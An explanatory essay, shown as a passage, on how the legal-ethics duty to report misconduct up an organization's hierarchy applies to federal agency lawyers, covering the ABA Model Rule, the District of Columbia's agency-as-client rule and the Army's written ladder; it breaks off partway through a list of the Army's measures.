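# Reporting Up the Ladder When the Client Is a Federal Agency

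## The reporting-up rule and what it leaves open for government lawyers

Each U.S. state adopts its own ethics rules for lawyers, usually by adapting the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Model Rule 1.13 covers lawyers whose client is an organization, such as a company, a university or a government department. An organization can act only through people, whom the rule calls constituents. When a constituent breaks the law in a way that is likely to harm the organization, the lawyer must usually take the matter to a higher authority inside it, which lawyers call reporting up. Disclosing the matter to someone outside the organization is called reporting out, and the conditions for that are much stricter.

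In a company, the reporting path ordinarily ends at the board of directors. The rule directs a federal agency lawyer who knows that her superior is breaking the law to "higher authority," but it doesn't specify who that is. Her superior's boss may have ordered the violation, and the head of the agency may have approved it. Beyond the agency are the Attorney General, who runs the Justice Department, and the President, whom few agency lawyers will ever meet. The ABA recognized this difficulty but declined to resolve it.

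State ethics rules apply to federal lawyers, and Congress made this explicit for Justice Department lawyers in the McDade Amendment of 1998. In March 2026 the department proposed a regulation that, according to *New DOJ Ethics Proposal Reads As Attempt to Avenge McDade Amendment Loss* (Anello and Albert, 2026), would effectively exempt its lawyers from regulation by state bars. In *The Academy Advocates for the Rule of Law* (2026), the executive committee of the International Academy of Trial Lawyers urged the department not to adopt it. The two sides disagree about who enforces the rules, but neither disputes that a reporting-up rule exists or how it is worded.

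### What the rule requires

Under paragraph (a) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13*, the lawyer represents the organization, "acting through its duly authorized constituents." The official who assigns her work is ordinarily just one of those constituents. The ABA returned to the point in January 2025 in Formal Opinion 514. According to the summary in the Oklahoma Bar Association's *Ethics and Professional Responsibility*, a lawyer for an organization generally owes its constituents no duties under the Rules unless she also represents them. People who work with such a lawyer every day can easily forget this, and the ABA Journal's *Employees, shareholders and others can get confused about an organization counsel's client* reports that the ABA worried some of them would be harmed by relying on a mistaken idea of her role. Paragraph (f) requires her to explain to constituents who her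 client is once she knows, or should know, that the organization's interests are adverse to theirs.

The duty to report up is in paragraph (b), and it arises only when several conditions hold together.

The duty applies only if the lawyer *knows* of the misconduct. The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, so suspicion is not enough. The official comments soften this a little. In the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client*, which follows the current ABA text closely, they provide that circumstances can establish knowledge and that a lawyer "cannot ignore the obvious."

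The rule applies when the lawyer knows that an officer, employee or other associated person is doing something, intends to do it or refuses to do it. Refusals matter in government, where failing to act can be illegal. An official who withholds money that a statute orders him to spend falls within the rule as much as one who signs an unlawful contract.

The misconduct must occur in a matter related to the lawyer's representation of the organization, though the wrongdoer need not have used her work to commit it. So a procurement lawyer who hears about unlawful hiring in another bureau has no duty under this paragraph, even if she decides to act on what she heard.

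The conduct must also violate either a legal obligation to the organization, as when an employee embezzles from it, or some other law, if a court could reasonably treat the violation as the organization's own, as when a sales manager pays bribes to win business for the company.

Finally, the violation must be likely to cause the organization substantial injury. For a company, this usually means financial losses such as fines, damages, or lost contracts. Injury to an agency is harder to define. An agency that unlawfully refuses to pay benefits may finish the year in a better financial position, and the comment on government lawyers gives no example of what should count as substantial injury.

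When all of this is true, the lawyer must do what is reasonably necessary in the best interest of the organization. She must refer the matter to higher authority unless she reasonably believes that the organization's interest does not require it. If the circumstances warrant, she must go to the highest authority that can act for the organization "as determined by applicable law." The ethics rule thus leaves the identity of the highest authority to other law, either corporate law or, for an agency, whatever constitutional and administrative law governs it.

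The Nebraska comments give a rough sequence. A lawyer may first ask the constituent to reconsider or suggest that he get another legal opinion. If he innocently misunderstood the law and accepts her advice, the matter can end there. If he persists against her advice, she must have a higher authority review the matter. In a serious or urgent case, she may need to go to a higher authority without speaking to him. She may also bring an important matter to the highest authority even when the rule does not require it.

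The reporting-up rule does not apply when an agency lawyer merely thinks a lawful program is foolish. Lawyers ordinarily have to accept the decisions that constituents make for the organization, including decisions that run serious risks, even if they doubt the decisions are wise.

### Reporting out, and the lawyer who loses her job

Paragraph (c) applies if, despite the lawyer's reporting up, the highest authority insists on a violation of law or fails to address it in a timely and appropriate way. The act or omission must *clearly* violate the law, and the lawyer must reasonably believe that substantial injury to the organization is reasonably certain, whereas paragraph (b) requires only that injury be likely. Even then, disclosure is optional ("may"), while reporting up under paragraph (b) is mandatory ("shall"). She may reveal confidential information even if Rule 1.6, the general confidentiality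 rule, would not allow it, but only as much as she reasonably believes necessary to prevent the injury to the organization. Paragraph (c) does not cover injury to others, so if the victims are members of the public, she must look to the separate exceptions in Rule 1.6.

Mark Fucile's *RPC 1.13*, a column in the Washington State bar's magazine, explains how the two kinds of report differ in practice. A report up stays within the client, so it ordinarily preserves confidentiality and attorney-client privilege. A report out deliberately breaks confidentiality, and the rule doesn't specify who should receive it, which depends on the circumstances. The comments to Maryland's version, *Md. R. Att'y 19-301.13*, describe the lawyer's choice as one between the injury that the governing board's conduct will cause and the injury that the lawyer's disclosure will cause.

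Paragraph (d) removes the permission to disclose outside the organization when the information relates to a lawyer's work investigating an alleged violation of law for the organization, or defending the organization or its people against a claim arising out of one. According to the comments, this exception lets organizations get the full benefit of counsel when they investigate or defend themselves. On its face, it would cover a large share of the government's litigators, who defend agencies against claims that they have broken the law. These lawyers can still report up. They also still have a duty under Rule 3.3 not to mislead the court, which, according to the comments, Rule 1.13 does not limit.

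Paragraph (e) addresses retaliation but gives the lawyer no remedy. A lawyer who reasonably believes that the organization discharged her for reporting under (b) or (c) must take the steps she thinks necessary to make sure that the highest authority learns of the discharge. The same duty applies if she withdraws in circumstances that would have called for a report. The requirement is meant to keep a manager from hiding a problem by firing the person who raised it.

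Not every state has these provisions. The current text came out of the ABA's comprehensive review of its rules in the early 2000s, which coincided, as Fucile recounts, with the collapse of the energy company Enron and questions about the conduct of its lawyers. Before that, reporting up was one of several optional measures. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* preserves the older form. A Kansas lawyer must still act in the organization's best interest, and the measures she "may" take include asking for reconsideration, advising that a separate legal opinion be sought and referring the matter upward. If the highest authority insists on a clear violation of law, the rule refers her to Rule 1.16, on withdrawal, and does not provide for disclosure. William Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, counted fifteen states with rules resembling the old version, among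 them California, Texas, Florida and New York, and twenty-nine with rules resembling the new one. Two lawyers in the same federal agency may therefore have different duties, depending on where each is a member of the bar.

### A company lawyer goes to the board

The Ninth Circuit's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) shows how reporting up works when an organization has a highest authority. Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad, a company that sold medical products abroad. Because a jury had found for him, the court recounted the evidence in the light most favorable to him.

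By 2011 an outside lawyer had found evidence that Bio-Rad employees were violating the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the federal statute against bribing foreign officials, in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia. In China he had found warning signs but no improper payments. Late in 2012 Wadler and a colleague finally obtained complete sales documents for one Chinese transaction, and the colleague thought they showed bribery. Wadler testified that he told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, and that Schwartz answered that he was not going to do anything about it. Wadler then collected about 160 sets of Chinese sales documents. He found that thirty percent of them fit a practice an employee had described, in which the company padded shipments with free products that did not appear in the official count.

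On February 8, 2013, Wadler sent a memorandum to the board's audit committee. He wrote that he believed there were "serious and prolonged violations" in China and that senior managers must have known. The committee let him hire an outside law firm, Davis Polk & Wardwell, to investigate. On June 4 the firm reported to the full board that it had found no evidence to date of any violation in China. Schwartz fired Wadler three days later.

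Wadler sued and won $10.92 million plus interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the verdicts under two federal whistleblower statutes but upheld the one under California public policy, leaving roughly $8 million in place. The claim under one of those statutes, the Dodd-Frank Act, failed because the Supreme Court had since held that the Act does not protect purely internal reports, the kind Rule 1.13 encourages.

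Wadler may not have "known" of a violation, as paragraph (b) requires. He wrote of "possibilities for bribery," and the investigators did not bear him out. But the comments permit a lawyer to take a sufficiently important matter to the top without certainty, and lawyers for public companies are also subject to a rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that, in Simon's account, requires them to report up whenever they encounter evidence of a securities violation or a breach of fiduciary duty. The case is useful here because of the audit committee, which stood above the chief executive, owed its duties to the company, could pay for an independent inquiry and got an answer in less than four months. The committee was clearly part of Wadler's client. An agency has no body quite like it. The agency's head usually answers to the President, and whoever can overrule the head may be in a different department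 or branch of government.

### The government comment

The ABA addresses how the reporting-up duty applies to government lawyers in one paragraph of commentary. It states that the duty applies to governmental organizations, but acknowledges that a government lawyer may find it harder to identify the client precisely and calls that question "beyond the scope of these Rules."

The client may be one particular agency, a whole branch (the executive, for instance) or the entire government. The drafters give the example of a bureau head who acts unlawfully or refuses to act. In that case, the client for purposes of the rule may be either the department to which the bureau belongs or the relevant branch of government. The client can therefore be a larger body when the wrongdoer is more senior. This makes sense, because a lawyer who treated the bureau as her client could report no higher than the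 bureau head himself.

The drafters do not extend the example any further. If a cabinet secretary is breaking the law, then by the same reasoning the executive branch would be the client, and the lawyer would report up toward the White House. If the President gave the order, the client would seem to be the government as a whole, which has no single highest authority.

The definition of the client decides whether a report stays within the client or counts as a disclosure to an outsider. Suppose an agency lawyer writes to the Attorney General about the conduct of her department's secretary. If her client is the executive branch, she has reported up and revealed nothing to an outsider, and paragraph (b) may require the letter. If her client is the agency, the same letter is a disclosure to an outsider, and she needs paragraph (c) or some other law to justify it. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*,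 which discusses an article on government lawyers by the law professor Kathleen Clark, makes the general point that the broader the client, the less confidentiality there is.

Jurisdictions define a government lawyer's client differently. Under the comment to a separate rule on governmental clients published by the North Dakota Courts, the client is "generally the government as a whole." Washington State has added paragraph (h), under which an outside lawyer hired by a particular agency represents only that agency unless a written agreement or notice states otherwise. In the District of Columbia, the client is the agency that employs the lawyer unless a law, regulation or order expressly provides otherwise, according to the D.C. Bar's *Proposed Changes to Rule 1.6(k)*.

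The comment also says that a government lawyer may have authority under other law to question official conduct more extensively than a private lawyer could. It adds that, because public business is involved, "a different balance may be appropriate" between keeping confidences and making sure that someone prevents or corrects the wrongful act. It does not describe that balance, extend paragraph (c) for government lawyers, or relax the paragraph's conditions, so a lawyer facing discipline for a disclosure could cite the sentence but could not show that it covered her. The comment also defers to statutes and regulations that define the duties of government and military lawyers, and some bodies have set their own rules. The Army, for instance, has a written reporting ladder for its lawyers.

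This language is older than the present rule. The comment in the Kansas version, where reporting up is still optional, already refers to the bureau head and the different balance. It is firmer about who the client is, saying that the client may sometimes be a specific agency but "is generally the government as a whole." The current text drops that default, adds the possibility that the client is a single branch, and puts the whole question outside the scope of the Rules. Maryland's comment is the same in substance as the current one, and a note at its end appears to attribute this part of the text to the ABA's "Ethics 2000" amendments. So the revision that strengthened the duty to report up also made it less clear to whom government lawyers should report.

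### Confusing the client with the boss

Simon, a law professor at Columbia, argues that the problem goes beyond one vague comment. He thinks lawyers habitually mistake the interests of an organization for those of its senior managers, an error he calls the Managerialist Fallacy. His best-known example is Vinson & Elkins, the law firm that advised Enron. Its lawyers said in their defense that when clients ask whether they can do something, the lawyer's job is to find a legal way to do it. But the people asking were managers, some of whom were later convicted of fraud, and the defense did not address whether they had authority to speak for the client in such a matter.

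Simon argues that loyalty to an organization means fidelity to the legal structure that constitutes it. The lawyer asks who has authority to decide under that structure, then whether the decision is reckless or self-interested, and in doubtful cases moves up a level. He finds Rule 1.13 badly drafted. It requires actual knowledge, although ordinary fiduciary law would have an agent pass on any material information. It also requires both illegality and likely harm, so a manager who spends large sums against the board's express instructions may fall outside it. He questions why disclosure outside the organization is optional if it is really necessary to save the client from substantial injury. He adds that Rule 1.4, the general duty to keep a client informed, already covers every case of reporting up without these limits. Fucile is more favorable, saying that the rule gives lawyers important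 guidance and has largely met the hopes of the committee that brought it to Washington State. The two views are partly compatible, since a rule may be a useful prompt in easy cases and still fail in hard ones.

Simon's main government case comes from California. In 2000 Cynthia Ossias, a staff lawyer in the state's Department of Insurance, found that the elected Insurance Commissioner had settled with insurers for far lighter penalties than his staff had recommended. In return, the insurers agreed to contribute to organizations that he controlled and that in practice promoted his career. When a member of a state senate oversight committee asked about the settlements, Ossias gave him information. The Commissioner fired her for breach of confidentiality. He resigned under pressure after the facts came out, and his successor rehired her. The state bar decided not to discipline her but stopped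 short of declaring that she had been right.

Most of the argument at the time was over whether some exception to confidentiality protected Ossias. Simon thinks this is the wrong place to start. He argues that the Commissioner had a large personal conflict of interest and so had no authority to demand silence on the client's behalf, whether the client is the department, the executive branch or the state of California. If Ossias had no unconflicted superior to defer to, she had to judge for herself what the client needed. Simon compares her to a lawyer whose client has lost mental capacity, since Rule 1.14 allows that lawyer to consult people able to protect the client. I find his argument about the Commissioner's authority persuasive, but the comparison less so.

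Under the ordinary law of authority, a conflicted official cannot act as the client, which leaves the lawyer without one. The comparison with a client who has lost mental capacity is shakier, because an official accused of corruption will usually deny it, and a lawyer who misjudges him will have taken over a decision that was the official's to make. Simon replies that lawyers are no worse at recognizing bad faith than at recognizing mental impairment.

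Simon also sees an opposite danger in government, where lawyers can define the client so broadly, as "the People" or "the United States," that nobody can instruct them. He draws on an example from the legal scholar Geoffrey Miller, in which the Secretary of Education asks a department lawyer to defend an aid program that includes parochial schools. She is confident that the program is unconstitutional, but there are respectable arguments that it is not. Miller concludes that she should make them, since the Secretary has the authority to choose the position and the courts will decide whether the program is constitutional. Simon finds this plausible, and notes that her case is much easier than the Ossias case because the Secretary's authority was clear and everything happened in public.

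Simon doubts that a government lawyer can usually reach the top of the federal ladder. The President can attend to only a tiny fraction of the executive branch's business, so it would rarely make sense to tell a government lawyer to refer a hard question to him as a company lawyer might refer one to the board. Congress has also given some decisions to particular officers, and it is uncertain how far the President can control those decisions. Simon suggests treating the highest officer to whom the lawyer has effective access as the top. This settles where her ladder ends, but a junior lawyer with access to nobody above her division chief would get there very quickly and then face the question of reporting out.

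### When a senior lawyer has already answered

Few agency lawyers face such judgments alone. They work under senior lawyers, who work under a general counsel. This line of supervision, called the technical chain, runs alongside the line of command. Rule 5.2 governs when a junior lawyer may rely on a supervising lawyer's answer. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.2. Responsibilities of a subordinate lawyer*, the ethics rules bind a lawyer even when she acts at someone else's direction, but she does not violate them if she follows a supervising lawyer's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty."

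According to the comments, someone has to decide a question that is open to argument so that the office can take a consistent position, and that authority ordinarily belongs to the supervisor. If the question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers are equally responsible for acting on it. A supervisor's order can also be relevant to what the junior lawyer knew. A junior lawyer who files a frivolous pleading on instructions commits no violation unless she knew it was frivolous.

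If the lawyer with the lawbreaking superior takes the matter to her general counsel, who reasonably concludes that Rule 1.13 does not require a referral to anyone higher, Rule 5.2 lets her stop there without fear of discipline. It does not require her to stop, however, and the comments to Rule 1.13 still allow her to raise an important matter further up. Rule 5.2 covers only a supervising lawyer's judgment on a question of professional duty, so an assurance from the program official does not protect her. It also does not protect her if the question was never really arguable, which she may discover only afterwards.

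*The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct* argues that the protection in paragraph (b) is not worth having. It says the paragraph applies so rarely that it is hard even to invent a case for it, and that where it does apply, there is little reason to excuse a junior lawyer who carried out an unethical order. The protection may matter most in large government offices, where a junior lawyer can be several levels away from the person who made the decision.

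### Five possible recipients

If the technical chain does not resolve the matter, a federal lawyer looking for someone with the power to act has five main candidates:

- the agency head, meaning the secretary, administrator or commission in charge of her department or agency;
- the Attorney General, whose department conducts most of the federal government's litigation;
- the President, who presides over the executive branch;
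- an inspector general, an official whom Congress has placed inside an agency to investigate it and to report both to its head and to Congress;
- a court, where the matter is already before a judge whom the lawyer has a duty not to mislead.

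## The District of Columbia rule that the agency is the client

Paragraph (k) of the D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.6* makes the agency that employs a lawyer her client by default, which gives members of that bar more help than most lawyers have in choosing among these recipients. The rule reaches many federal lawyers because many agencies have their headquarters in Washington. It appears to be the only one of its kind; a Bar committee that reviewed it in 2020 found nothing similar in the Model Rules or in the rules of any other jurisdiction.

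According to the comments, the drafters chose the employing agency because it gives lawyers "a commonly understood and easily determinable point" for identifying the client. In 1988, the Bar's special committee on government lawyers had already recommended treating the agency as the client in normal circumstances. The committee, quoted in Kathleen Clark's *Government Lawyers and Confidentiality Norms* (2007), thought "the public interest" too vague a standard for regulating lawyers. It also feared that a lawyer whose client was the entire government could do as she saw fit, restrained only by her agency's internal discipline.

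The comments define "agency" to include executive departments, independent agencies, special commissions, legislative committees and courts, to the extent that they employ lawyers to advise them. They do not specify which body is the client when one agency is part of another, so a lawyer in a bureau of a large department could argue that the client is either the bureau or the department.

Paragraph (k) is part of the confidentiality rule, but it also shortens the reporting ladder in Rule 1.13. If the agency is the client, the highest authority that can act for it is ordinarily the agency head, and the Attorney General and the President are outside the client.

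There are two ways around this. First, under the exception in paragraph (k), a statute, regulation or order could name a different client. Second, Rule 1.13 leaves the identity of the highest authority to other law, so a lawyer could argue that the President, who can dismiss most agency heads, is the agency's highest authority even though he is not part of it. The comments do not settle whether that argument is correct, and a lawyer who relied on it would be risking her license.

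### Reporting up, but not out

The District's Rule 1.13 imposes the same duty to report up as the American Bar Association's Model Rule, but it omits the paragraph permitting disclosure outside the organization and the paragraph on lawyers who lose their jobs for reporting. According to the comments, the District omits the first because it protects a client's confidences to the same degree whether the client is a person or an organization. If the highest appropriate authority rejects the lawyer's recommendation, she "should accept" the decision, as she would accept an individual client's decision to keep something secret, unless Rule 1.6 authorizes disclosure.

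The D.C. Bar considered the ABA's version soon after the ABA adopted it in 2003. Its *Proposed Amendments to the District of Columbia Rules of Professional Conduct* (2005) records that the reviewing committee presumed in favor of the District's approach wherever the local court had chosen to depart from the Model Rules. The committee still recommended a new exception to confidentiality for when a client has used the lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. That exception, now paragraph (d) of Rule 1.6, covers both individuals and organizations.

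Erika Stillabower's column in the Bar's magazine, *The Lawyer as Whistleblower* (2024), considers a private-sector example. Sarah is a compliance counsel at a government contractor that is knowingly overcharging the government for computer services and supplying equipment that is vulnerable to hacking. She has raised the matter with management several times without result. Stillabower concludes that Sarah can go as high as the board but cannot report anonymously to the government unless a statute or other substantive law provides otherwise or one of the narrow exceptions in Rule 1.6 applies. Stillabower adds that in the District, Rule 1.6 limits even disclosures that other rules would require, including those under Rule 3.3 on candor to the tribunal. A D.C. lawyer may therefore be less able to rely on disclosure to a court than a lawyer in a state that follows the Model Rules.

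Suppose the administrator of a federal agency refuses to pay grants that a statute requires the agency to pay. An agency lawyer takes the matter to her general counsel, who agrees with her, and together they tell the administrator that he is breaking the law. He refuses again. If he is the highest authority, the lawyer has done all that the District's Rule 1.13 requires of her.

The exceptions in Rule 1.6 would probably not help her. Paragraph (c) covers crimes likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm, and the bribery or intimidation of witnesses and court officials. Paragraph (d) requires a crime or fraud, the actual use of her services to further it, and substantial financial injury to someone else. The people who expected the grants may well suffer that injury, but an unlawful refusal to spend money is not necessarily a crime or fraud. Paragraph (e)(6) allows her to reveal confidences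 to her own lawyer to get advice about her duties. Any wider disclosure would have to rest on the provision for government lawyers.

### Disclosures that other law authorizes

Rule 1.6(e)(2)(A) allows any lawyer to make disclosures that the ethics rules permit or that a law or court order requires. Part (B) also allows government lawyers to make disclosures "when permitted or authorized by law." If a statute permits but does not require employees to report a violation to some official, a government lawyer can rely on it under part (B), but a private lawyer cannot rely on it under part (A).

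According to the comments, the authority may come from a statute, an executive order or a regulation, depending on the powers of whoever issued it. If a law let the lawyer with the lawbreaking administrator write to the Attorney General, the letter would be permissible even though the Attorney General is not part of her client. Statutes that protect whistleblowers are the obvious candidates, but the comments describe part (B) as covering disclosures that the government authorizes its lawyers to make "in connection with their professional services to the government," and an employee who reports her own superior may not be providing a professional service. Part (B) also does not protect a disclosure that no law authorizes. In *In re Tamm*, a Justice Department lawyer who had given confidences to a reporter admitted that he had violated Rule 1.6.

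Clark reaches a similar result for lawyers in places without such a provision. She argues that a government client consents to disclosure through the laws that control its information. If those laws require the release of a document, the client has consented, whatever a particular official would prefer, and if they forbid it, the client has refused. She extends the argument to whistleblower statutes. She also proposes that governments set up procedures for approving such disclosures in advance, so that each lawyer does not act on her own reading of the law.

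Her argument depends on whether Congress can consent on behalf of an agency. That is plausible, since Congress creates agencies and decides what they may keep secret, but it fits awkwardly with a rule under which the agency alone is the client. Part (B) avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the client's consent.

### The proposal to delete the rule

In early 2018 the D.C. Bar's rules committee began to examine Rule 1.6(k) because lawyers kept asking who the government lawyer's client was. It published its conclusions for comment in June 2020. The *Committee Draft Report on Proposed Changes to Rule 1.6(k)* concedes that the paragraph gives a clear and simple answer, but calls that answer "demonstrably incorrect" for many government lawyers, including most of those at the Justice Department.

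The rule is difficult to apply to Justice Department lawyers because they spend much of their time representing other parts of the government. The committee found no statute, regulation or order that expressly identifies their client, so under paragraph (k) their client would be the Justice Department itself. The department disagrees. In 1982 its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives legal opinions to the executive branch on the Attorney General's behalf, issued an opinion on the Attorney General's role as the government's chief litigator. The committee quotes it as stating that the client is "the United States as a whole, as articulated by the Executive." OLC usually put the word "client" in quotation marks when it meant an agency the department was representing. If such an agency wants to dissociate itself from the Executive's legal or policy judgment, the department's lawyer must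 put the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed ahead of the agency's wishes.

Clark gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer defending the Agriculture Department in a lawsuit. The lawyer may call Agriculture her client in conversation, but a statute reserves the conduct of litigation to the Justice Department. If the Secretary of Agriculture wants to make an argument that would hurt other agencies, the Attorney General can overrule him. Clark concludes that this lawyer's client is the whole executive branch. Under OLC's slightly different formula, the client is the United States, but only the Executive may speak for it. The two formulas usually lead to the same result, but they could differ if the Executive itself were breaking the law, since a lawyer for the United States might then doubt that the Executive was speaking for her client.

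The committee proposed deleting paragraph (k) and adding a comment to Rule 1.13, which begins by stating that there is no universal answer to who a government lawyer's client is. Under the comment, a lawyer would consider how the law defines the government body, how it is funded, and whether it has independent legal authority over the matter. In general, the client would be the organization "that has the authority to direct the lawyer's work," speaking through someone authorized to speak for it. The comment notes that this will often be the employing agency and that Justice Department lawyers usually represent the United States. It advises outside lawyers to agree with the responsible officials on who the client is, preferably in writing.

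The new comment would have extended the reporting ladder for a Justice Department lawyer by making the President part of her client. It would have done much less for the lawyer whose administrator is withholding grants, because her agency directs her work and the administrator speaks for the agency. She would also have lost the certainty of paragraph (k) and would have had to identify her client before she could safely report to anyone beyond the administrator.

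The proposal seems to have gone no further. The committee's recommendations ordinarily go to the Bar's Board of Governors and then to the D.C. Court of Appeals, which adopts the rules. The D.C. Bar still lists the draft as a June 2020 report for public comment, with no later Board report or court order on it. The court has amended Rule 1.6 twice since then. Its *Order Adopting Proposed Changes to DC Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025) dealt mostly with technology, outsourcing and prosecutors. Miller, Grossman and colleagues list the order's changes to Rule 1.6 in *HWG Ethics & Malpractice Group Client Alert*, and the definition of the government client is not among them. The second set of amendments concerned the terms that clients impose on their lawyers, according to the D.C. Bar's *Court of Appeals Amends Rules Regarding Client Demands in Engagement Letters* (2025). Paragraph (k) was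 still in the Bar's text in September 2026. The court's April 2025 order acted on proposals that the committee had made in February 2020, so a long delay does not prove that anyone rejected the draft.

### If the agency head is the wrongdoer

Clark collects the answers that courts, officials and scholars have given about who the government lawyer's client is. Under each answer, a lawyer whose administrator is breaking the law would report to a different person or body.

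The Federal Bar Association treated the agency as the client in Opinion 73-1 (1973). The best argument for this choice is that, in practice, a lawyer needs an identifiable person to instruct her and an identifiable group with whom she can speak freely. Some state authorities take the same view in particular cases. In *Conflict of Interest in the Context of Successive Federal Employment* (2024), the Maryland State Bar Association's ethics committee advised a lawyer who had changed federal employers that he had been the attorney for a specific agency, not for the larger organization to which it belonged. But that opinion was about conflicts of interest, where defining the client narrowly is convenient because it leaves lawyers freer to change jobs.

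On the agency view, the lawyer can report no higher than the administrator. The Federal Bar Association's opinion might help her, because it includes an agency's leaders in the client only "insofar as they are engaged in the conduct of the public business." An administrator who held back grants to extract personal favors would fall outside that description, much as Simon thinks the California Insurance Commissioner did, but one who held them back because he disliked the program would not. Even in the first case, the agency view does not identify anyone to replace the administrator as the highest authority to whom she can report.

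The agency view works better at a commission. Clark notes that a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission can appeal a decision to the commissioners but no further. If the chairman is the wrongdoer, the lawyer can still report to the other commissioners, as Wadler reported to Bio-Rad's audit committee.

The legal scholar Geoffrey Miller, who devised the parochial-school example, thinks that an agency lawyer's duties run to the executive branch, headed by the President. He argues that in a system of checks and balances, Congress and the courts can defend themselves and do not need executive lawyers to represent them. Michael Paulsen, another law professor, reaches the same conclusion from the constitutional structure of the executive branch. On this view, a lawyer who writes to the Attorney General or the White House is reporting up the ladder.

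Other scholars, including Peter Strauss, share Simon's doubt about powers that Congress gives directly to particular officers. They argue that a President can pressure or dismiss a secretary without holding the secretary's legal authority. If so, the President might be able to replace the administrator but not pay the grants himself.

The executive-branch view also fails when the wrongdoing comes from the top. Clark's example is Mark Felt, the FBI official who leaked details of the Watergate investigation to the reporter Bob Woodward. She asks whether today's ethics rules would have justified the leaks if Felt had been acting as a lawyer. Felt was loyal to the FBI, but Clark thinks his client would have been the executive branch, so he would have had to go first to the FBI director, the Attorney General and the President. She finds no sign that he confronted any of them, and concludes that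 Rule 1.13 would not have justified the leaks. But the last step would have been to complain to President Nixon, whose own White House was trying to thwart the investigation.

Robert Lawry argued in 1978 that the client is the federal government as a whole. He thought it confusing to call the agency the client, since a lawyer can always pursue a matter at least to the Justice Department and perhaps to the President. His view also appears to allow the lawyer in the grants case to tell a member of Congress, which has some appeal because the administrator is defying a statute that Congress passed. But it runs into the danger Simon described, that a client can be too broad to instruct its lawyer. If the administrator tells her to keep quiet and a senator tells her to talk, Lawry's view gives her no way to choose between them. Lawry seems to have had doubts, because a year later he wrote that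 the client was the head of the lawyer's agency or department.

Several courts have gone further and named the public as the client. The Connecticut Supreme Court described the people of the state as the real client of the state's attorney general. In 2002 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, refused to let a former state official use attorney-client privilege to keep his conversations with government lawyers from a grand jury, reasoning that those lawyers owed their ultimate allegiance to the public. The Second Circuit, in New York, rejected much the same argument three years later. The moral argument for treating the public as the client is that officials hold their powers on the public's behalf and have no legitimate claim to a lawyer's help in hiding their crimes.

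However, the Seventh and Second Circuit cases concerned what prosecutors could compel a lawyer to reveal, not what she may volunteer, so they do not establish where she should report. If her client were the public, she could tell any citizen about the administrator, including a journalist, and would not need to report up a ladder. The California Supreme Court rejected one version of this idea when a city resident claimed that, as a member of the public, she was the city attorney's client and could waive the city's privilege. Miller calls the notion of a lawyer for the public interest incoherent because people disagree so much about what that interest is.

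The remaining position is that there is no general answer. Section 97 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of the subject, takes this position, and so does Clark. Her method is to list the possible clients, ask which are subordinate to others and which can act independently, and then examine the lawyer's relationship to each. She draws on a 1985 California case about a county counsel who had advised the county's civil service commission. Ordinarily his client would have been the county, but the county could not simply overrule the commission and had to sue. The court held that the commission was a separate client.

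This is the most convincing of the positions because it ties the lawyer's client to the way the government distributes authority. Under it, the lawyer whose administrator is breaking the law can usefully ask whether anyone above him can lawfully reverse his decision. If the statute lets a department secretary overrule him, the department is a plausible client and the secretary is the next person to report to. If the statute gives the decision to the administrator alone, the answer depends on how much control the President has over powers that Congress assigned to someone else. Clark acknowledges that lawyers who disagree about presidential power will also disagree about who the client is. An agency lawyer would have to take a side in that dispute before she could know whether a letter to the White House was a report up or a breach of confidence.

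## The Army's written ladder for its lawyers

The Army has spared its lawyers much of this difficulty by writing down who their client is and where they should take their concerns. Its version of Rule 1.13 is part of Army Regulation 27-26, the Department of the Army's *Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* (2025). The current edition is dated 26 March 2025, but apart from administrative updates it only recertifies a text from 2018. The regulation binds the Army's civilian lawyers and its uniformed lawyers, known as judge advocates. The Army can impose administrative sanctions on lawyers who break the mandatory rules and can refer them to the state bars that license them.

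### The client is the whole department

Under paragraph (a), an Army lawyer ordinarily represents the Department of the Army "acting through its authorized officials." These officials include the commanders of armies, corps, divisions and brigades. A lawyer who advises a brigade commander therefore has the department as her client, and the commander speaks for it only on the brigade's official business. The main exception is when the Army assigns a lawyer to represent an individual soldier, who then becomes her client.

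The commander may claim confidentiality for the Army's benefit but not for his own, and higher authority in the Army can overrule him. According to the comments, he cannot use the Army's confidentiality to hide personal misconduct from Army authorities. The lawyer can therefore tell the commander's superiors what the commander is doing, if they have an official need to know, without disclosing anything outside the Army.

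A brigade commander could make only a weak argument that his lawyer's client is the brigade alone. Paragraph (a) supports him by defining "Army" as the department "or the organizational element involved," but his superiors can overrule him on confidentiality.

The ladder is much less clear for an Army lawyer assigned to a joint command, which combines forces from several services. The Army's ethics rules still apply to her, but according to the comments she owes her loyalty to the joint command, and Rule 1.13 does not name anyone above that command for her to report to. Lawyers at joint commands advised on the 2025 strikes on suspected drug boats.

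### When an Army lawyer must act

The duty arises much as it does under the Model Rule, when a lawyer knows of a violation in a matter related to her work. The Army also applies it to conduct that is "adverse to the legal interests or obligations of the Army."

The Army left out the Model Rule's condition that the violation be likely to cause the organization substantial injury. This avoids the problem of defining injury to a government body. An Army lawyer has to consider how serious the violation is when she decides how to respond, but her duty begins whether or not the violation is likely to injure the Army.

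Conduct adverse to the Army's legal interests would seem to include an official's abandoning a strong claim against a contractor as a favor to a friend, even if no statute forbids it. The Army's version requires neither illegality nor likely harm in such a case, so it meets Simon's objection that the Model Rule requires both.

The rule applies when the lawyer "knows" of the conduct, but one comment extends it to a lawyer who "has reason to know." Under the regulation, comments provide guidance and do not add obligations, so a lawyer with strong suspicions probably has no enforceable duty. The comments still allow her to bring any sufficiently important matter to the Army's highest authority.

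### The five measures

Once the duty arises, the lawyer must do what is reasonably necessary in the Army's best interests. Paragraph (b) lists five measures that she may take:

1. ask the official to reconsider;
2. advise that someone obtain a separate legal opinion for the appropriate authority in the Army;
3. tell the official that she is obliged to protect the Army's interests and must consider discussing the matter with supervisory lawyers, in her own office or higher up;
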